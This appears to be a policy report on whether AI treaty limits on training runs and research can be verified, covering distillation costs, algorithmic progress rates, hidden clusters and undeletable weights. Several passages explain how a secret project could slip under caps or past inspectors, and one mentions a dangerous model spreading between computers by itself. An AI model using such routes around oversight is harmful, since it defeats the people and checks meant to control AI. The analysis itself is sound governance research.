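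Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who are better placed than most to know what the companies have learned. They write that the limited data would rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they do. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Those figures would also help treaty negotiators decide what size of hidden cluster is too small to matter.

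If large experiments are essential, a training-run cap would also restrict research, because many of the experiments would exceed the cap. But anyone content to build models just below a strict cap would need less compute for relevant experiments. A test at one-hundredth the scale of a 10²⁶-operation run takes 10²⁴ operations, or about ten years on eight H100s. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, the corresponding test takes 10²² operations, or five weeks on the same hardware.

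### What AI researchers add so far

Better researchers may save more compute than additional ones, because they waste fewer experiments. The evidence on how much AI helps reduce this waste is recent and mixed.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. In the past, tripling efficiency has taken roughly three times the research effort. So if a 7-point gain makes research about three times as productive, each advance raises productivity enough to produce the next. That works out to about 15 percent more research productivity per point.

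The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If the 16 points account for all of that gain, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

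Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But the benefit from each point appears to be growing, so an average since early 2025 may understate the latest models' contribution. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which the MIT results contradict. If the calculation is roughly right, large-scale progress up to Opus 4.8 still depended on growing teams and clusters, which outsiders can track to some extent. Above the threshold, outsiders could no longer tell from chip counts that progress was speeding up.

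AI agents also seem to stop finding improvements sooner than people do. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many volunteers have already worked to optimize. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run on inference and chips. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1 percent of extra speed. On a problem like this, a secret project couldn't expect steady gains just from leaving its agents running.

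Agents look stronger when the test measures how well they choose experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI agent always wrote the code, so differences in programming skill did not affect the results. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations at 40 percent of top speed, which is slightly more than it took to discover the Transformer.

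Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem and kept the best result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, typically needing about 17 hours on the chip to match what that expert did in 40. With only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.4. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly and shows no sign of accelerating.

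If the same advantage applied to larger experiments, research that takes an expert a month on 1,000 H100s would take Opus 5.5 about 13 days on the same chips, leaving inspectors less than half the time to notice. TasteVal cannot confirm this, because all of its experiments ran one after another on a single chip, and every problem came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, two Claude models became about half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

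To look for original ideas, they also had another AI model sort 540 final solutions by how much each departed from published work. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so the problems may not have required anything new. The AI solutions mostly combined or adjusted known methods. Such work can still make a model considerably better, and it can all be done on a single chip that inspectors are unlikely to find.

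## What distillation can pass on without a large training run

A developer can also make a model more capable without discovering anything, by training it on the outputs of a better one. This is called distillation, and the better model is the teacher and the other the student. DeepSeek published six students alongside its R1 model in January 2025. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that one of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 73 percent of the problems on a hard math exam for American high-school students. Eight H100s could have done that student's final training run in about a week, so it would count for little under a cap that covered only this run. But the teacher and the model that became the student both came from far larger runs.

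### Learning from probabilities or from text

A model that classifies pictures gives each possible answer a probability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small models to reproduce all of a large model's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. The large model might give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability for a picture of a BMW, but that is still much higher than the probability it gives "carrot". By reproducing these probabilities, the small model learns some of what the large model learned about which things are alike.

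The probabilities come from this formula:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all answers j

Here z is the score and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher's scores are 5 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 95, 5 and 0.6 percent. At a temperature of 4 they are 57, 27 and 16 percent, so the wrong answers have much more influence on what the student learns. The student then trains to make this loss as small as possible:

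loss = w × T² × H(teacher, student) + (1 − w) × H(correct answer, student)

The cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, is large when the student gives a low probability to an answer that the teacher or the answer key favors. The comparison with the teacher uses the high temperature, and the comparison with the correct answer uses a temperature of 1. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the teacher's influence on each training step. Hinton and colleagues got the best results when the comparison with the teacher had much more weight than the comparison with the correct answer.

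"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" compared a large network with a smaller one on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors and the smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. In another experiment, a small network was trained this way on images that included no 3s. After one number in the finished model was adjusted, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned roughly what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

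A language model's possible answers are the tokens that could come next, so a student can compare its probabilities with the teacher's at every token of a text. That normally takes access to the teacher's weights, or an owner who is willing to share the probabilities. The other version of distillation needs only text. The teacher answers many questions, and the student trains to predict the answers:

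loss = −average of log(probability that the student gives each token the teacher wrote)

Developers use the same loss to train a model on any text, whoever wrote it.

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives the usual rules for estimating the compute used in distillation. Training a student takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running a model, whether to write or score text, takes about two. These estimates exclude the compute used to build the teacher.

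### What DeepSeek's students cost

DeepSeek trained its students on about 800,000 samples of text, most of them worked solutions to math and programming problems. If each sample had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with the 32-billion-weight student would take:

- tokens = 800,000 × 5,000 = 4 × 10⁹
- operations = 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰

Eight H100s at 40 percent of top speed could do this in about three days. The real run was larger because the samples averaged 5,355 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. That comes to between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or six to nine days on the same GPUs.

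Creating the samples took more chip time than training the student. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the samples took about 5,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That equals eight chips working for 26 days. Writing the samples that DeepSeek kept would take just 3 × 10²⁰ operations, because the teacher uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. The chip time was higher than this figure suggests because generating text makes poor use of a chip's speed and DeepSeek threw many answers away. At the paper's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the samples cost $10,000 and the student's training cost roughly $3,000.

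### How much of the teacher's ability survives

| Model | Math exam (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student with 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
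| 32 billion, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The scores are percentages. The 32-billion-weight student kept about 90 percent of the teacher's score and did far better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The smallest student lost much more. It easily beat GPT-4o on the math exam but did only half as well as GPT-4o at programming, and its science score was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Math scores alone would therefore make distillation look more complete than it is. But DeepSeek gave its students no reinforcement learning, which it believed could have improved them substantially.

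Distillation also reduces the hardware needed to run a model. At one byte per weight, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of eight H100s, while the 32-billion-weight student fits on one H100. But that student needs nearly as many operations per token as R1, so a cluster already large enough to hold R1 could not run many more agents by switching to it. The 7-billion-weight student needs only about a fifth as many operations as R1, but is much less capable.

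These results are nearly two years old, and a teacher that is far ahead of its student can be harder to learn from. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes students getting worse as teachers become more sophisticated and the teachers' answers become harder to imitate. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes measuring this difficulty for a single correct solution by showing the student part of it and counting how often the student can finish the rest. The teacher's style can also matter. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers of the same size and nearly identical accuracy, one of which had learned to write shorter solutions. Learning from that teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96 to 56.88 percent.

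Other evidence is more favorable to strong teachers. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) advises developers to check first that distillation improves the student at all and, if it does, to choose the better teacher when the available ones differ a lot in performance. Lei and colleagues also found a partial remedy in training the teacher to write in a way the student can follow. A treaty should therefore not rely on the gap between teacher and student to keep abilities from spreading.

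### When a model learns from its own best answers

A model can also act as its own teacher. It attempts each problem many times, a checker keeps the correct solutions, and the developer trains the same model or a smaller one on them. The improved model can then move on to harder problems. DeepSeek created most of its 800,000 samples this way, using an unfinished version of R1. Software compared mathematical answers with known results and ran programs against test cases, and another model judged some of the rest. DeepSeek then trained both R1 and the students on the samples.

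Repeated attempts help because a model that usually fails may sometimes succeed:

chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 32 independent attempts give it a 97 percent chance of at least one correct solution. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems with a single attempt and 90.0 percent when only one of 64 attempts had to be right. Training a model on its correct solutions can make it more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

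This can extend what AI can do, because the checker supplies information the model lacked. Reinforcement learning draws on the same kind of information. DeepSeek rewarded an early model, R1-Zero, for correct answers and proper formatting, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without a stronger model to learn from. This training took 101,000 chip-hours, at least 58 times as many as training the 32-billion-weight student.

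The approach can go wrong without a dependable checker. When DeepSeek had a model judge how helpful the answers were, the rewards kept rising while performance in programming contests fell. It therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. AI research can be only partly checked, because short experiments can test some new methods but not those whose benefits appear only at scale.

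Harder problems also take more compute. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, collecting 600,000 correct solutions of 6,000 tokens each means generating about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ tokens. For a model like R1, that takes 19 days on 16 H100s running at 10 percent of their top speed. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it takes about 310 H100s for 100 days. A group can avoid this search if it only wants to copy what a teacher already does well, but going well beyond any existing model might require enough chips to leave a gap in the records. DeepSeek similarly called distillation economical and effective, but thought that going further might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

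### Reports of unauthorized distillation

Many leading companies let customers use their models without giving them the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using such access to copy Claude's abilities. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) repeats Anthropic's figures of more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. It told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes this as the largest known case involving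 Anthropic.

That is about 36 times the number of samples DeepSeek had. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-weight student on all the exchanges once would take 1.1 × 10²² operations, just above the level at which the draft treaty would require monitoring. But we can't tell from the number of exchanges how many Alibaba used for training or how much they helped.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained from other companies' models. They listed GPT-5 among the models used to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which is hard to follow because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months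 after both. They may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

DeepSeek has said it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not intentionally added any such text in the last phase of pre-training. These statements do not cover the data it used in later training. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique.

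Whatever the true scale, Anthropic could count the accounts and exchanges because it ran Claude as a service under its control. Chip records would not have revealed them. A treaty could require companies to report signs of large-scale distillation, which would give verifiers evidence they lack for most other research. Such reporting would work only for teacher models whose weights remain private. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download either model and use it as a teacher without the developer knowing, and a cap on new training runs would not change that.

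### Counting the teacher's compute

The amount of training compute a regulator would attribute to DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student depends on what the rule counts. The student began as one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table assumes that Alibaba pre-trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the same amount DeepSeek used for V3.

| What the rule counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| The student's final training run | About 2 × 10²¹ |
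| That run and the generation of the samples | About 4 × 10²¹ |
| Both, plus the student's pre-training | About 3 × 10²⁴ |
| All of these, plus the teacher's training | About 6 × 10²⁴ |

The totals differ by a factor of about 3,000. By itself, the student's final run is below even the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² operations.

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the European Union's AI Act suggests including the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating training data in a model's total. For DeepSeek's student model, counting the generated data would only double a very small total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, regulators also count the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose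 AI models* (2025).

New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. DeepSeek's samples and training run together cost about $13,000, so a similar project would not have been covered even with a frontier model as the teacher. In March 2026 the state removed the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

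*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. Inspectors would then need to know where the training data came from. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that would issue a receipt for each stage of training. Inspectors could follow the receipts back to the model's random starting weights and add up the operations, counting each only once. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that the records must account for data from outside the cluster, because it may contain the results of earlier computation. None of this would help with a teacher trained before the system existed, unless its developer had published a reliable figure for its training compute.

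Even with perfect records, it is hard to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student's total. If a rule counted all of it whenever the training data included any of the teacher's text, nearly every new model would be assigned the compute of OpenAI's models, since their answers are all over the web. Counting in proportion to the amount of text would count too little. In the DeepSeek example, the samples equal only 0.03 percent of the text assumed for the student's pre-training, so the student would be assigned about 10²¹ of the teacher's more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, although those samples gave it most of its skill at hard math problems. A better rule might count all of the teacher's compute whenever a developer deliberately used the teacher to produce training data. But inspectors would then have to establish what the developer was trying to do, which is the same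 difficulty that makes research limits hard to verify.

Inspectors would find few signs in the work itself to distinguish forbidden distillation from ordinary commercial use. The teacher model writes samples by solving math problems or correcting code, as it would for any customer. Training the student looks like the fine-tuning that businesses do to adapt a model to their own documents. At a declared site, inspectors could ask for the training data and test whether a stronger model had probably written it. They could still mistake a permitted project for a forbidden one, because a company building a cheap homework tutor might use the same teacher, the same problems and the same eight chips.

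## How long visible limits hold if software progress continues unseen

If better algorithms keep weakening a fixed cap, a model that takes a large, visible cluster today will eventually fit under it. The wait depends on how far below today's models governments set the cap and on how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows:

years until it fits = log(operations needed today ÷ operations allowed) ÷ log(yearly gain)

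### How fast the requirement falls

The lowest of the usual estimates is about threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes their result as a halving of the required compute every eight months, which is 2^(12/8), or 2.8-fold a year. It also gives a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of using open models. The agreement among these figures is a little less impressive than it looks, because the last one concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

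A treaty would be more concerned with abilities such as programming than with predicting text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used test scores. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale and related each model's position on it to its training compute:

C = k × log F + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was:

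exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and found a rate of about ninefold. A secret project with few chips would resemble those models more than the largest ones.

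The range of 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window* mixes different quantities. Its upper end comes from Scher's 2025 MIRI post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. This is the right measure for a violator trying to match a known model, but Scher expected less than 60. The median of his trends was 16-fold, and he forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post found a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a given test score plausible, but thought it overstated real progress because later developers are more likely to train their models toward the tests and because test questions leak into training data.

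Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better data. If so, a violator would need to obtain or produce that data, which is harder than copying a formula.

### When a capability fits under a cap

The table gives the number of years until a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today takes fewer. The hardware figures assume 40 percent of an H100's top 16-bit speed, as before.

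| Operations needed | Hardware that would be enough | 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 20-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 H100s for 100 days | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 H100s for 100 days | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 8 H100s for under 4 days | 10.5 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The middle row is the draft treaty's strict threshold. If the compute needed to match a 10²⁶-operation model fell sixfold a year, a violator could match that model without exceeding the threshold after about two and a half years. The treaty's hardware rule would fail soon afterward. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep undeclared under that rule, can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year at half their top 8-bit speed. The compute needed would fall to that level in 4.8 years at threefold a year, 3.0 years at sixfold and 1.3 years at 60-fold.

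All of these rates describe an industry that was hiring, publishing and buying chips as fast as it could. A research limit would slow it down. Scher guesses that a ban would leave at most a tenth of the effort. If it left a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, 2.6 years would become 26. Progress may slow less than that, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If it varied with the square root of effort, 2.6 years would become about eight. Either way, a cap would last much longer even if some people broke the research limit. But checkers would not know how fast the remaining secret work was going, and a state could replace missing researchers with AI agents.

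The last row of the table is the least reliable, because many methods that help in large runs help much less in small ones. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency grows at the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. They note that the requirement might be falling faster at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹.

Davidson uses invented numbers to show how growing compute can inflate an estimate of software progress. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tried the new methods in a run of only 10²⁵ operations, it might find that the old methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of only 2.5 times. A hundredfold reduction in the compute needed would take 3.8 years at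 3.3-fold a year and five years at 2.5-fold. A violator who has to keep shrinking the run might gain even less.

Small runs have still improved a lot. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a 100,000-fold reduction would take about 12 years. But GPT-2 was a weak model by today's standards, and the last row assumes that one server could reproduce a leading 2026 model's abilities in a few days. Distillation could make this possible sooner, and Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate.

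### What Anthropic's figures mean for a cap of 10²⁶

The table's starting point may be too high. Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer. Anthropic clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, as backslashN pointed out. If a leading model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the requirement has to fall only about 30-fold to reach 10²⁴. That takes 3.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, 1.9 years at sixfold and ten months at 60-fold.

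A cap of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have allowed most of Anthropic's releases this year. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's judgment that a developer that put no limits on the speed of its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶. It would need plenty of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, but a cap on individual runs does not limit total compute.

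California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers have extra safety duties. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. Neither law bans larger runs, so setting the threshold too high only exempts some developers from paperwork and oversight. In a treaty that caps training runs, it would let frontier AI keep advancing.

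The largest models may still have used more. Nesov made this point in a reply to backslashN, guessing that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since might be about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would then still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. These are an outsider's guesses, but Nesov is right that how much the news weakens a treaty depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody has measured.

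The same discussion raised a problem for Plan A, a proposal that would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances. Publication was supposed to be safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use the advances. But if leading models need less compute than the proposal assumed, publication also helps hidden projects. Another commenter concluded that hidden projects would be easier than the plan allowed for, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

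### Losses that governments could not undo

Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*, and Scher both think governments would need to limit research as well as training runs. Barnett expects a cap on training runs alone to work for a few months at most. He wants both limits in place before AI can do AI research by itself. Until then, a secret program has to recruit scarce experts, whom rivals can watch. Afterward, it needs only a copy of a capable model and enough chips to run it.

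*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new approaches, including longer inference | Distributed training; failure of research limits | None |
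| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can act on its own | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

All five entries in the first column concern methods or models, which people can copy very easily. Governments cannot make people forget a published algorithm, but they could in principle find and collect scattered chips, although Barnett thinks that would take great political effort.

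Several of the pathways also reinforce one another. If research limits fail, algorithms improve, and better algorithms can lead directly to a dangerous model. If that model can do research, limits on human researchers matter much less, and algorithms improve even faster. This is why Barnett treats a failed research limit as more than a gradual problem, even though he rates the failure itself as only difficult to reverse.

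The list includes developing a dangerous model separately from releasing one because the owner could not prove to other governments that the model had been deleted. An inspector can notice a missing chip, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Ordinary training also creates many copies, since developers spread the weights over many chips and save intermediate versions. Even a complete and honest log of the training run would not prove deletion, because someone could have extracted the weights from the hardware without leaving an entry. This would be easiest for the developer, who controls the building. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

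Other governments would therefore have to assume that a copy still existed and watch for anyone running it, even on a few chips. Barnett thinks that if the weights became public, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using them. He cites a RAND report that considered electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet as responses to a dangerous model that could spread between computers by itself. He doubts that even those measures would be certain to work.

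Governments manage some dangerous knowledge that nobody can erase, such as how to build nuclear weapons, by controlling the materials. Controlling chips is a fair comparison for algorithms, which are useless without them. The comparison is weaker for a finished model, because training, the expensive step, is already over.

### Whether the moment has already passed

At the end of 2026, models don't do AI research on their own. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that AI's contribution was not yet large enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

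Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that share is too high. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas, and some of the credit belongs to those chips. Tadepalli uses this formula:

pace of progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles useful labor, progress speeds up by 46 percent when compute stays the same and by 100 percent when research compute also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra compute is counted separately. This strengthens the case for rules that restrict research compute.

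The formula is also moderately encouraging for checkers. A secret group with as much labor as a leading company but a hundredth of its research compute would progress at about an eighth of the company's pace. To match the company's pace, the group would need 43 times as much labor. AI agents might supply that labor, but running thousands of them also takes chips. The exponents are assumptions, and a modest change in them would change the answer considerably, as with the earlier formula for replacing experiments with researchers.

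So Barnett's deadline has probably not passed, if it means models that can do the research with no help. But *The Closing Window* also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or if somebody could modify it to do so. Its plan lets people keep using existing models without monitoring, on the grounds that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. That claim was easier to accept before METR's estimate. If AI accounts for most of a doubling in the pace at Anthropic, or even a little under half of it, it is hard to say that the company's best models don't help substantially.

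Taken literally, the plan would then have to include monitoring inference from the first day, which Barnett says may be prohibitively difficult. However, a model can exist without a violator being able to use it. Anthropic has not published the weights of its Claude models, so a secret project would have to steal them or train something comparable. Barnett's order of events could still work if governments treated protecting those weights as urgent. It would be much less likely to work once a model of similar ability was available for download.

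Governments might also miss the point at which models became able to do the research. According to 机器之心, Anthropic revealed three unreleased models. The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. If that version is comparable to Epoch's own, the gap of about 7 points equals a tripling of algorithmic efficiency. Anyone judging Anthropic by its public models underestimated its capabilities by that much, and learned this only because the company chose to publish the scores.

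Barnett admits there is no clear point of no return. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or which model will be able to start a rapid acceleration. He therefore recommends acting early on measures that cost relatively little: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing monitoring equipment, and requiring companies to report their models' abilities. None of these would stop development, so governments would lose little if his fears proved exaggerated.

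### Lowering the cap and buying time

Governments can lower a cap as software improves. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators update their thresholds as the technology changes and combine them with other measures. Its thresholds are meant to identify models that need scrutiny, but a cap could be updated in the same way. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell sixfold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two to keep the same abilities out of reach.

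The limit of 16 H100s for an undeclared cluster would have to shrink at the same rate, to fewer than three after one year and less than half a chip after two. Even if software progress were only threefold a year, the limit would fall below a single H100 after two and a half years. From then on, inspectors would have to control individual chips. Barnett expects that governing AI through compute would become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

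With a cap of 10²⁴ operations, governments could delay these reductions, because the cap is a hundredth of a 10²⁶-operation run. If software progress were sixfold a year, nobody could match today's 10²⁶-operation models under that cap for about two and a half years. A cap of 10²⁶ has no such margin. To lower either cap by the right amount, governments would need to know the rate of progress, including any secret progress. If they assumed threefold progress a year and a violator achieved sixfold, the cap would be four times too high after two years.

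Each reduction would also affect more developers. Epoch AI projects that a growing number of models will exceed any fixed threshold, so regulators will need to handle many more models or raise the threshold. Lowering it would add even more models. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a safety threshold of 10²⁵ could burden smaller companies, and puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan's figures, published a few days later, suggest that the gap between the threshold and most of Anthropic's models is much smaller. Even so, if a threshold for safety duties meets this much resistance, a falling limit on what anyone may train would meet more.

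A limit that eventually fails can still be worth having because it gives people time to prepare. Researchers could work on controlling AI systems, software companies could fix security flaws, and governments could build the monitoring equipment that Harack and colleagues thought would take about five years. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold for about half of that period if software efficiency improved sixfold a year, and for most of it if efficiency improved threefold. A research limit that worked even partly could cover the rest. Companies see some value in much shorter delays. 机器之心 reports that Amodei postponed the pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting model weights. At the sixfold rate, six weeks of progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by about a fifth.

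Delay is less useful if only the violator keeps working. A secret project that progressed at a third of the industry's old pace would never have caught up in an open race, but it could overtake rivals who had stopped. Delay therefore helps compliant parties only if they can keep hidden projects slow or use the time to prepare for one that succeeds.

Ending the delay could also be dangerous. If governments capped training runs but let research continue, developers would accumulate better methods that they were not allowed to use at full scale. After two years of sixfold annual progress, lifting the cap would have the same effect as giving every developer 36 times as much training compute at once. Governments could avoid such a jump by raising the cap in steps and testing the new models at each step.

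## What checkers could see under the limits proposed in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their letter did not specify a rule, and IFP, a Washington think tank, objected that pacing could mean many policies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given place build AI above a given level of ability.

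By December, company leaders and members of Congress had proposed more specific limits. Most would restrict when a company may use a model or how capable its models may become, so checkers would have less need to judge the research itself.

| Proposed limit | What it restricts | What a checker has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Using a new model for AI research too soon | When training ended and what the model did next |
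| Loss limit | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | The model's loss on text it has never seen |
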